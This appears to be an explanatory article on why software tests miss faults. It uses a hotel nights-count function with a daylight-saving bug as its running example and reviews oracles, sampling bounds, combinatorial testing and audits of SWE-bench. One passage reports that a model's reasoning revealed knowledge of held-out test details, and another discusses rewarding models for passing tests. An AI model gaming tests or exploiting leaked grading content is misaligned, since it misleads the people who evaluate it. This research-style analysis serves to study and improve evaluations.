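# Why software tests are hard to write for real deployments, and how that limits code generation by trial and error

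## What a software test checks and how models use tests to write code

A software test runs a program under conditions chosen in advance and applies a rule that marks the outcome as a pass or a fail. Programmers use tests to find faults before users do, and to notice when a change in one part of a program breaks another. More recently, language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have also begun to use tests when writing code. A model can write a program in seconds, run the tests, look at what failed and try again, and the natural place to stop is when every test passes. People then end up using the program that passed, along with any faults the tests didn't expose.

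### Input, environment, oracle

Whoever writes a test case chooses an input, an environment and a test oracle. The input is the data that goes into the program. The environment is the machine, its time zone, the library versions, the contents of the database and any other programs the code interacts with. The test oracle determines whether the output is right, and it can be a stored value, a rule, another program, or a person who looks at the result. A test suite is the set of test cases that a program must pass.

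Programmers name tests partly by how much of the system they run. A unit test runs one function or module by itself. An integration test runs several parts together and checks what they pass to one another. An end-to-end test runs the whole system as a user would, for example from clicking "book" to receiving the confirmation email. A regression test, which can be any size, checks that a change hasn't broken something that worked before.

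Take a function that counts the nights in a hotel booking. It receives an arrival date and a departure date, and the hotel multiplies its answer by the room price. One obvious way to write it is to take the local midnight at which each date begins, count the seconds between the two midnights, divide by the 86,400 seconds in a day and round down:

$$\text{nights} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_{\text{departure}} - t_{\text{arrival}}}{86400} \right\rfloor$$

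Here is a suite of three test cases for it.

| Arrival | Departure | Seconds between midnights | Function returns | Expected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | 6 January 2026 | 86,400 | 1 | 1 | pass |
| 12 January 2026 | 19 January 2026 | 604,800 | 7 | 7 | pass |
| 30 January 2026 | 2 February 2026 | 259,200 | 3 | 3 | pass |

That is a single night, a full week and a stay across the end of a month, which looks like a sensible spread. The function is still wrong. European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2000/84/EC* (2001) starts summer time in every member state at 1 a.m. Greenwich Mean Time on the last Sunday in March, and the European Commission's *Calendrier de la période de l'heure d'été* (2021) gives that Sunday as 29 March for 2026. In Central Europe the clocks jump from two to three that morning, so 29 March lasts 23 hours, or 82,800 seconds. Divide by 86,400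 and the result is about 0.96, which rounds down to 0. A guest who arrives on 29 March and leaves on 30 March pays for no nights at all. (The missing hour falls before the guest has even checked in, but the function counts from midnight.)

A tester who thinks of clock changes could still miss this fault. If the tester adds the October change instead, the day has 25 hours, or 90,000 seconds. Dividing that by 86,400 gives about 1.04, which rounds down to 1, so the test passes. Only a stay that includes the short day in spring can expose the fault, and some of those don't. A guest who stays from February to November gets the right count, because the hour lost in March comes back in October.

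The other two choices can also go wrong. If the suite includes the stay of 29 March but runs on a server set to universal time, which has no summer time, the two midnights are 86,400 seconds apart. The faulty function then returns 1 and passes, even though the input and expected value are right. If the tester instead fills in the expected values by copying the existing function's output, the suite will list 0 for 29 March, and a correct function will fail. Anyone can count the nights of a hotel stay on a calendar, but for many programs there is no such easy way to find the right answer. Researchers call this the oracle problem.

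### Passing the suite and being correct

Passing its suite shows that the nights function gives the expected results for three stays in winter, not that it is correct for every stay the hotel will ever sell. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch (a set of edits to existing code) plausible if it passes a specified suite, and correct only if the patched program does what its users need across the whole range of its operation. The paper also points out that running more tests samples more of the program's behaviour but doesn't make any of the expected outcomes more trustworthy.

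A test suite can pass a wrong program, which is a false pass, or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection. To use invented numbers, suppose a model writes 1,000 versions of the nights function, 200 of them correct, and somebody runs them all against one suite.

| | Passes the suite | Fails the suite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 190 | 10 (false rejections) | 200 |
| Wrong programs | 80 (false passes) | 720 | 800 |
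| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The false-pass rate is the share of wrong programs that the suite accepts, here 80 out of 800, or 10%. The error share among passing programs is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, here 80 out of 270, or about 30%. The two are easy to confuse because both count the same 80 programs. Someone deciding whether to trust a program that passed needs the error share.

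The error share also depends on the model, as a little algebra makes plain. Write $c$ for the share of all programs that are correct, $a$ for the false-pass rate and $r$ for the share of correct programs that the suite rejects. Then

$$\text{error share among passing programs} = \frac{a(1-c)}{a(1-c) + (1-r)c}$$

With $c = 0.2$, $a = 0.1$ and $r = 0.05$, this gives the 30% above. If a weaker model or a harder task means that only 2% of the programs are correct, the error share rises to 84%, even though the suite catches the same fraction of wrong programs. This assumes that $a$ stays fixed, which is probably not quite true, since a stronger model's mistakes may be subtler and slip through more often. Wu and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and audits of using tests to judge patches, but declined to combine the results into one overall rate of wrong patches because the studies' candidates come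 from different populations.

### Write, run, read, try again

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a model with tools to edit files and run commands by itself. *Best practices*, part of its documentation, advises users to give the model a check it can run, such as a test suite or a build. The model then does the work, runs the check, reads the result and repeats until the check passes. According to the documentation, the user has to catch every mistake if there is no such check.

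With the hotel function, the model's first attempt might count every day from arrival through departure, so it returns 2 for the stay of 5 January. The test runner prints that it expected 1 and got 2. The model then rewrites the function to divide seconds by 86,400 and runs the suite again. All three tests pass and the model stops, although the function fails to charge for the night of 29 March. Every step worked as intended, but nothing in the feedback pointed to a clock change, so the tests gave the model no reason to keep going.

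After a failure, the model can revise its program using the error message, or it can resample, which means discarding the program and generating new, independent ones until one passes. Many systems do both. Resampling avoids carrying over a bad first idea, but Wu and colleagues note that each extra sample is another chance to get a wrong program that passes the tests.

The loop is older than language models. Wu and colleagues trace it to automated program repair, a field that has spent more than a decade building tools that search for patches. GenProg, an early system, searched over variants of a faulty program and used tests to guide the search. Language models changed the quality of the proposed patches and the size of the programs. SWE-agent, for instance, lets a model move through a whole code repository, edit files and run tests, while Agentless splits the job into finding the fault,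 repairing it and validating the repair.

The loop above uses tests to choose an answer. Developers also use them to train models, by rewarding a model when its programs pass. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, on real coding tasks by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. One of its stated aims was for the model to run tests repeatedly until they pass. Researchers use tests to grade benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. A false pass lets a wrong program ship from the loop, rewards the model for writing one during training, and makes a benchmark score too high. A false rejection wastes attempts in the loop, penalises good code during training, and makes a capable model look worse than it is when it is benchmarked.

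How much a passed test shows also depends on whether the model could see the test. Visible tests are those whose content or results reach the model while it works, while held-out tests run only after it has finished. The three January tests were visible and the model shaped its program to them, which alone makes passing them weak evidence that the program is correct. A booking for 29 March, kept back until the end, would have been a held-out test. Even held-out tests may not give an independent judgement. Wu and colleagues warn that tests written by the same model may share the misreading of the task that produced the faulty patch.

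### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the evidence on models and tests comes from one family of benchmarks. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. After further checks, 2,294 tasks remained. In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch without seeing the tests that will grade it.

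Those tests come from the developers' own fix. For each task Jimenez and colleagues took the test files that the original pull request had edited and ran them twice, once without the developers' solution and once with it. They then sorted the tests by what happened:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. They stand for the issue itself, and every task has at least one.
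- Pass-to-pass tests pass both times. They are regression tests, there to catch a patch that fixes the issue and breaks something else.

Tests that fail after the developers' fix don't affect the grade. To grade a model's patch, the benchmark software restores the old code, installs it in an environment prepared for that release of the project, adds the developers' test files, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the results counts as a failure.

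The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so for a typical issue only one test checks whether the patch did what the issue called for. The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the developers edited. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that a patch may therefore pass while introducing bugs elsewhere, which would make reported scores too high.

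False rejections, where a test fails a correct solution, were the first problem to be found. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user complains that a function ignores one of its settings. The grading test requires the function to issue a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is being phased out) with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion the model never sees. A model could therefore fix the problem in a reasonable way and still fail the test.

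OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task, and threw out any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious problem. The screeners flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might fail valid solutions. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. The screening form had one scale for vague issue descriptions and another for tests that reject good patches, but tests that accept bad patches could be reported only in a free-text box for other major problems. One of OpenAI's examples of a good task concerns a crash in sympy, an algebra library, on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1). The line that sympy's developers added to the tests checks that same expression, so a patch that fixes the crash only for that expression and few others would pass the check along with a patch that fixes the bug in general.

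The screening still missed many of the flaws it was meant to catch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the 138 of the 500 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. Reviewers judged 59.4% of them materially flawed. In 35.5% the tests required implementation details that the task left open, and in 18.8% they checked for features that were not in the description. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the issue, so a valid patch that uses another name fails immediately. That task got through even though Jimenez and colleagues had a filter for this kind of naming problem.

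The 59.4% is a share of the tasks that a strong model found hard, not of the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full 500. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had put the invalid share at 5 to 10%, also by looking at tasks that models failed. An audit of failed tasks will mostly find false rejections, because false passes occur in tasks that models appear to have solved.

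Holding the tests back did not always keep their content from the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its staff had thought almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which release had added it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and the same style of grading. It has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken, and this time the faults include tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Agent-assisted reviewers gave that as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and human engineers in 9.4%.

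## Why a finite set of inputs covers little of real use

Around 1970, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. A passing test shows only that the program worked for one input in one environment, and almost any useful program accepts more inputs than anyone could try.

### Counting the inputs

A function that adds two 32-bit integers has $2^{64}$ possible input pairs, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. A machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to test them all.

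The hotel's nights function seems far more manageable because it takes only two dates. Ten years contain about 3,650 dates, and pairing each arrival with every later departure gives about 6.7 million bookings. A computer could run them all in seconds, although someone would still have to supply the right answer for each. A booking system takes more inputs. Ten room types, four party sizes, five discount codes and thirty currencies raise the count to about 40 billion, and a free-text box for special requests allows far more possibilities than those fields do.

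So testers sample. Suppose one of them draws one-night stays at random from 2026. One stay in 365 fails, the one that begins on 29 March, so the chance that $N$ tests all miss the fault is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^N$$

Ten tests miss it about 97% of the time. A thousand tests, far more than most people would write for such a small function, still miss it about 6% of the time.

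How the tester chooses inputs matters as much as how many they choose. If every test is a seven-night stay with a random arrival date, seven arrival dates in the year expose the fault, and ten tests find it about 18% of the time. If the tester instead picks two dates at random from the whole ten years, the average stay lasts more than three years. About a quarter of those stays begin in winter time and end in summer time, which loses the hour, so ten tests find the fault about 94% of the time. But hotels don't sell stays that long, so the failure rate of one in four can't be used to estimate how many guests the hotel will undercharge. That estimate requires tests that resemble real bookings.

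### Drawing tests from real use

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, built a testing method around this idea. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes an operational profile as a quantitative account of how people will use a system, including how often different inputs and conditions occur. The nights function would have one profile at a business hotel full of one-night guests and another at a beach hotel that opens in May, where the March fault would never appear.

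In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa uses a phone call forwarding service as an example. The service's profile lists its operations, such as entering a phone number or processing a fax call, with the probability of each. The testers had 500 test cases and assigned 85 of them (17%) to fax calls. They could take the frequencies from an earlier release, records of use or the product's business case, or estimate them if none of these were available. Musa thought that even a profile with errors was much better than none.

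The profile only sets how often each operation is tested, though. Within one operation, Musa's testers choose with equal probability among equivalence classes, which are groups of input values they expect the program to process in the same way. "Book a stay" would get its proper share of the hotel's tests, but whether any of them covered the short day would still depend on someone having thought to make clock changes a separate class.

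If the tests really are a random sample of use, a run of passes puts a limit on how often the program fails. Let $p$ be the share of real uses on which it fails. The chance that $N$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^N$. The larger $p$ is, the more surprising an unbroken run of passes becomes, and the usual convention is to rule out any $p$ that would make it less than 5% likely. The boundary is at

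$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

So after $N$ runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about $3/N$. The limit is 1% after 300 such runs and 0.1% after 3,000. A hotel chain that has tested 10,000 bookings without a failure and takes a million bookings a year still cannot rule out 300 wrong bills a year.

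A program with a failure rate above $3/N$ still has up to a 5% chance of passing all $N$ runs. The share of such programs among those that pass can differ from 5%.

The bound also rests on assumptions that are easy to break:

- The runs come from the profile of future use. Ten thousand bookings copied from last winter's records would all pass on the faulty function, and the resulting limit of 0.03% would hold for winter only.
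- One run has no effect on the next, and the failure probability stays the same throughout.
- The test oracle notices every failure.
- Nobody changes the program in response to the tests. If a model revises its code until $N$ visible tests pass, the tester needs a fresh sample, and the count starts again at zero.

### Reliability that testing cannot demonstrate

For some systems, getting $3/N$ low enough would take more test runs than anyone could carry out. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the usual requirement for life-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, as a failure probability between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ over a mission of one to ten hours. A control program that reads its inputs ten times a second processes 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour mission. To meet the strictest requirement, $10^{-9}$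 over those ten hours, its failure probability per input must stay below about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$.

A program that barely met this requirement would run for an average of $10^{10}$ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the average wait to 114 years. A single failure gives a poor estimate of the failure rate, and showing with 95% confidence that the program meets the target would take about three times as long, with no failures in that time.

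Butler and Finelli also rule out two apparent shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair failed on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend held, testers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

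The other shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program, run all the versions, and use the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, independently of one another, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But independence is an assumption, and confirming it at such low failure rates would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid. Researchers have tested the assumption at higher failure rates, and it did not hold. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

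Testing can still establish ordinary reliability. A hotel's software doesn't need to meet the $10^{-9}$ target, and for most business software a few thousand runs would support a useful claim. The harder part is knowing the profile and the right answers. Butler and Finelli also note an exception for slow systems. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the real system receives only one input a day, testers could meet even the $10^{-9}$ target in about 1.3 years, although checking the answers often takes longer than producing them.

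### Faults that need several conditions at once

Random sampling is a slow way to find a fault that appears only when two or more inputs have particular values at the same time. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a device that fails only when its altitude setting is 0 metres and its flow rate is below 2.2 litres a minute. A tester could try every altitude at normal flow and every flow rate at normal altitude without seeing the failure.

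Kuhn works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has collected evidence on how many conditions it usually takes to cause a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) brings together several such data sets. Among medical device recalls over 15 years, 109 reports gave enough detail to show how many conditions the failure needed. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of those flaws, and the most complex needed four conditions. In an early web browser and web server, more than 70% of the documented failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, the limit of six has since held in thousands of failure reports.

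If most failures take only a few conditions to trigger, testers can skip most combinations. For example, a booking form with three settings of two values each has eight combinations, but four tests can cover every pair of values from different settings.

| Test | Guest | Payment | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | member | card | euro |
| 2 | member | cash | pound |
| 3 | non-member | card | pound |
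| 4 | non-member | cash | euro |

Test 2 reveals a fault that affects members who pay in pounds. If the fault occurs only when those members pay by card, it depends on three conditions, and all four tests miss it.

The saving grows with the number of settings, because each test covers many pairs at once. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has $10^{20}$ combinations. Each test covers 190 of the 19,000 possible pairs of values, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests, and one tool does it with 180. Covering every combination of four values takes at least 10,000 tests and in practice perhaps 20,000, which a program can generate but is too many to write by hand.

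Tests that cover every pair of input values can still miss many bugs. In one study that Kuhn and colleagues review, pairwise tests of planning software for a NASA spacecraft found over 80% of the bugs in some categories but only about half of those in the engine and the interfaces. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends testing combinations of four to six values where strong assurance matters, but notes that even these tests don't guarantee that testers find every defect. The evidence may also slightly overstate how well the method works. Of the 342 software recalls, 233 lacked the detail needed to count the conditions that triggered the failure, and failures that need many conditions are probably the hardest to describe.

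A more basic limit is that somebody has to decide which dates, prices or text values the program will treat alike, and faults often occur where that judgement is wrong. The hotel's March fault needs only the right pair of dates, so by NIST's count it is among the simplest. Combination testing would still miss it if the testers had sorted arrival dates by month and picked 10 March to stand for all of March. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the fault that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 needed a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4 had reached. They also warn that combination testing may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events.

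### How closely developers' tests resemble use

Researchers have rarely measured the gap between tests and use directly, because doing so requires recordings of both. Wang, Brun and Orso (2017), in *Behavioral Execution Comparison*, obtained these recordings for four Java systems. For JetUML, an editor for software diagrams, they recorded 83 students drawing diagrams for a course project. Most of the students were professional developers taking an online master's degree. The other three systems were widely used libraries, collections of code that other programs call. For each library, they ran the tests of five client projects and treated the calls that reached the library as use.

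The study then measured how much of the program's behavior in use had never occurred in the developers' own tests. It counted the program statements that ran and short sequences of consecutive calls, such as opening, reading and closing a file.

| System | Statements run in use but not in tests | Call sequences seen in use but not in tests |
|---|---|---|
| JetUML | 13.0% | 80.5% |
| Log4j | 10.8% | 70.4% |
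| Commons IO | 0.5% | 35.4% |
| Commons Lang | 0.3% | 24.3% |
| Average | 6.2% | 52.6% |

The first measure, coverage, is the share of code that the tests run. It was about 80% for JetUML, and users rarely ran code that the tests had missed. But users ran the code in different sequences, which neither the statement counts nor the method counts showed. Every JetUML test that copied something pasted it straight away, whereas some users copied, then cut, then pasted. Some chose Undo as their first action, before they had opened or created a diagram, and the program crashed. JetUML's developers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

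Wang and colleagues also used EvoSuite, an automatic test generator that aims for high coverage, to add hundreds or thousands of tests per system. The share of unseen sequences fell only from 80.5% to 76.7% for JetUML, and from 29.9% to 27.7% for the two libraries where the tool worked. Many of the new sequences were trivial, such as setting a value and immediately reading it back. A large number of extra tests can therefore leave the gap almost unchanged. EvoSuite predates language models, so tests written by a model might give a different result.

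Most of the unseen sequences behind the 52.6% are probably harmless. The field samples are also narrow, since eighty-three people drawing one kind of diagram will not do everything that users do with an editor, and a client project's tests only approximate its real work. A broader sample of use would probably reveal more behaviour that the tests never exercised.

Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, examined 119 bug reports from users to find out why the developers' tests had missed each fault. The reports covered plugins for the programming tool Eclipse, the office suite OpenOffice and Nuxeo, a system for managing web content. They blamed weak testing in about 30% of cases, including a plugin that reported a conflict between two identical files, even though detecting conflicts between versions of a file was part of its main job. They judged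 the other 70% of faults to be extremely hard to find before release.

The most common reason in that group was the large number of combinations. In OpenOffice, changing a paragraph in Verdana to bold italics made any text in brackets disappear. In other cases the developers had no reason to suspect that a condition mattered, as when a plugin failed on folders whose names ended in a space. Only 18% of the combination faults depended on particular inputs, and the rest involved files, plugins, operating systems and other parts of the program's environment.

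The 70% figure depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as reasonable effort. Two of them classified the reports independently and the whole group settled the disagreements, but they sometimes had no specification to consult. A tool that generates thousands of odd folder names might well include one with a trailing space. A model that writes tests with little effort also lets a team test more combinations, though it may not change which ones the team thinks of.

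The Verdana bug suggests how this can be true alongside NIST's finding that failures need few conditions. The bug needs three (the font, the brackets and the change of style), well within NIST's limit of six. A combination test would catch it if someone had listed "contains brackets" as a setting and given Verdana its own value instead of letting one font stand for all. Gazzola and colleagues likewise found that most failures took few user actions to trigger once the program was in the right state. Of the 70 hard cases where they could count the actions, 54 took three or fewer.

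Many of these faults could have gone unnoticed even if a test had reached the right state with the right input. In 44 of the 83 hard cases, the program kept running, and a user could recognise the failure only by already knowing the correct result.

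## How a test knows the right answer

A user who notices a wrong result already has some idea of the right one. For an automatic test, the writer must supply the right result in advance, or some other way to tell a good output from a bad one. The difficulty of finding that result or method is called the oracle problem.

The term "test oracle" dates from 1978. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed to programs that people write because they don't know the answer, such as one that calculates the load on every beam of a bridge.

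*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 694 publications on test oracles, the means of telling whether a program's output is correct. Researchers had made great progress in generating test inputs automatically, but much less in judging the outputs. The largest group, 317 publications, dealt with judging a program against a formal specification, which most testers in industry don't have. Only 56 dealt with what to do when there is no automatic oracle.

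### Where expected results come from

The simplest way to get the right answer is for a person to work it out and write it into the test, as with the three January stays. If the person got it right, the test catches any wrong output for that input. But someone has to work out the answer for each new input, and odd inputs take longer. Barr and colleagues cite case studies in which people judged outputs faster and more accurately when the test data looked like real text instead of random characters.

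A tester can do less work by running the program, saving its output and failing any later version whose output differs. Many regression tests work this way. They detect changes, so they miss any fault that was already there when the tester saved the output, and they raise a false alarm when someone changes the behaviour on purpose.

A language model that writes tests from existing code easily makes the same mistake. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) took 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They put faults into the new code and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed. They then gave a model the old code and the faulty new code and had it write regression tests for the change. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the model's tests passed on the faulty code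 and failed on the correct code, so fixing the fault would make them fail. Only 2.4% to 4.8% failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct code. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

Ordinary test generators would do worse, because they repair or discard any test that fails on the current code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept those tests to count them. They also found that 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so after several later changes to the project. However, the faults were artificial and every pull request had one, so these rates don't apply to pull requests in general.

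Another option is differential testing, which compares the program's output with that of a second, separately written program called a pseudo-oracle. A computer can compare millions of outputs without anyone supplying an expected value. Agreement means little if both programs contain the same mistake, a real risk given how often the separately written versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together. When the outputs differ, the comparison doesn't show which program is wrong, and sometimes both outputs are correct.

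Wu and colleagues describe an audit, PatchDiff, that compared model-written patches on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' own. Of 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, 260 behaved differently from the developers' patch on some generated input. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, since the right result for an input may be unclear, or the developers may have changed that behaviour by accident.

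A test can also check a property that every right answer must have. For instance, a sorting program's output must be in order. Such a check works on any input, but many wrong answers may also pass it. A sorting program that always returns an empty list would pass the ordering check. Some tools propose properties after observing a program run, so they can propose ones that hold only because of a fault in the program. Barr and colleagues cite a study of one such tool, Daikon, in which people misjudged half of the incorrect properties it had inferred.

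Metamorphic testing checks a relation between two or more runs of the same program. Take a program that computes sines to 100 digits. Few testers could say what the hundredth digit of $\sin 1.234$ should be, but they do know that

$$\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$$

so they can run the program on 1.234 and on $\pi - 1.234$ and compare the results. A program that mistakes radians for degrees returns about 0.0215 for the first and 0.0333 for the second, and fails.

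Some wrong programs satisfy the relation. The formula $4x(\pi - x)/\pi^2$ is a rough approximation to the sine, and it returns 0.954 for both inputs when the right answer is 0.944. A second relation exposes it:

$$\sin^2 x + \sin^2\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} - x\right) = 1$$

With the rough formula, the two squares add up to about 1.057. But a program that returns $-\sin x$ satisfies both relations. Each added relation rules out more wrong programs, and a correct program passes them all if the tester allows for rounding. According to Barr and colleagues, the hard part is finding the relations, which people mostly do by hand. The relations needn't be numerical. For example, if a traveller filters a list of hotels by star rating, every hotel that remains should have been in the original list.

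Testers can also check only for crashes and other obvious failures, such as hangs and memory corruption. This takes almost no knowledge of what the program is for, so it suits fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs. Wu and colleagues report that Opad, a tool that checks for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 patches that earlier work had labelled as wrong. That is a high share for such a simple check, but it may not hold for patches from other sources. Opad's evaluation also included a correct patch that set off an unrelated, older fault. Checks of this kind miss faults that only produce a wrong result, such as charging a guest for zero nights.

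DevelopSense, a testing consultancy, argues that a machine can observe only what someone anticipated and encoded, while a person looking at the output sometimes notices a problem they weren't looking for. But people are slow, and they disagree. In one study that Wu and colleagues review, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements on each. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62%. None of the developers had maintained the original projects, so they too had to infer what the software was meant to do. Cem Kaner, a teacher of software testing, argues in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that oracles, the means of deciding whether a program passed a test, are heuristics that are useful for making decisions but sometimes misleading.

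### Three oracles for the hotel

The hotel's nights function is easy to write a second way, by numbering the days of the calendar and subtracting the arrival's number from the departure's. For the stay of 29 March, this version returns 1 and the original returns 0. A computer could compare the two on all 6.7 million bookings in ten years without anyone working out an answer by hand. But if the same model wrote both versions, it might divide seconds by 86,400 in each, and both would return 0 for that stay.

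A general property is that any stay with a departure date after its arrival date lasts at least one night. The faulty function violates this property for the stay of 29 March, but not for the week from 26 March to 2 April, where it returns 6 nights instead of 7.

Checking a relation between runs can also find that error, but the choice of relation matters. Moving a stay by exactly a week should not change its length, and splitting a stay in two should not change the total. The table applies both relations to the function that divides seconds and to the model's first attempt, which counted both the arrival day and the departure day.

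| Relation | Stays compared | Dividing seconds | Counting both end days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move by a week | 22–23 March and 29–30 March | 1 and 0, fault found | 2 and 2, fault missed |
| Split in two | 28–30 March and its two single nights | 1 and 1 + 0, fault missed | 3 and 2 + 2, fault found |

Splitting the stay misses the clock fault because the lost hour removes one night from the whole stay and one night from one of its parts, so the totals still match. A tester could expose the fault with a stay from 1 February to 1 November, split at 1 June. The hour that returns in October corrects the total for the whole stay, but the first part is still one night short.

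### When the requirements run out

Suppose a guest books a room for the day, arriving at nine and leaving at five. Both versions of the function return 0, so the guest pays nothing. The hotel may want to charge for one night, or it may not rent rooms by the day. Whoever ordered the function asked for a count of nights and never mentioned day guests.

If a guest enters a departure date one day before the arrival date, both versions return −1. A test that stored this value as the expected result would fail a better function that refused the booking. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) warns that an expected value taken from running code can be consistent and still unsafe when the task description doesn't cover the input. Even agreement among several accepted programs doesn't prove that they meet the specification.

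The test author can leave such a case out or guess what the customer would want. Documentation is usually informal and incomplete, so it often doesn't settle the matter. Barr and colleagues note that specifications, where they exist at all, quickly fall out of date.

A small experiment suggests how far two readings of a requirement can diverge. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) took ten real bugs from a Java library and described the correct behaviour in everyday language, deliberately leaving some ambiguity. They wrote an oracle for each requirement and asked five language models to do the same from the description alone. The best model's oracles agreed with theirs on 89% of test cases on average, and the weakest model's on 66%. The researchers' own oracles, written after studying the fixes, matched the real program on only 96%.

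The pilot covers one library, and its models are well behind today's. More ambiguous wording also did not clearly lead to worse oracles. For example, all five models got perfect results on a time zone requirement with one of the highest ambiguity ratings.

In real projects, the missing information may exist where the programmer can't see it. One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the algebra library sympy that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The issue describes one missing root. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues, and its tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The developers of the repair system Agentless inspected the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and found that 10% lacked information a solver needed, such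 as names or exact strings.

### Loose and strict oracles

Barr and colleagues define the two ways an oracle can be wrong. Let $D(a)$ mean that the oracle accepts a program's behaviour $a$, and let $G(a)$ mean that the behaviour is right, according to an imaginary oracle that never errs.

$$\text{sound: } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a) \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$$

An oracle is sound if it accepts only right behaviour, and complete if it accepts all right behaviour. Unsound oracles allow false passes, and incomplete ones cause false rejections. An oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete, and outside trivial cases nobody has $G$ to compare it with.

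Suppose the hotel decides to refuse bookings with the dates in the wrong order. A strict test might require the exact message "Departure must be after arrival". It would reject a function that returns "Check-out is before check-in", even though both messages mean the same thing. A loose test might accept any error, so it would pass a function that fails on every booking because of a misspelled variable. The tester could instead require a particular type of error, but a programmer who had not been told which type would have to guess.

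Tests that come from a reference implementation often include details of this kind. A correct solution may look quite different from the reference. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct. Of these, 45 had different code from the developers' patches, and some changed a different part of the program.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

In two audits in 2026, OpenAI looked for these errors in benchmark tests and task descriptions. The 59.4% for Verified is a share of the tasks reviewers examined, while the roughly 30% for Pro is a share of the whole public benchmark.

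| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, agent-assisted review | SWE-bench Pro, engineers' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automatic filter flagged them | An automatic filter flagged them |
| Judged flawed | about 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
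| Share of the benchmark | at least 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |

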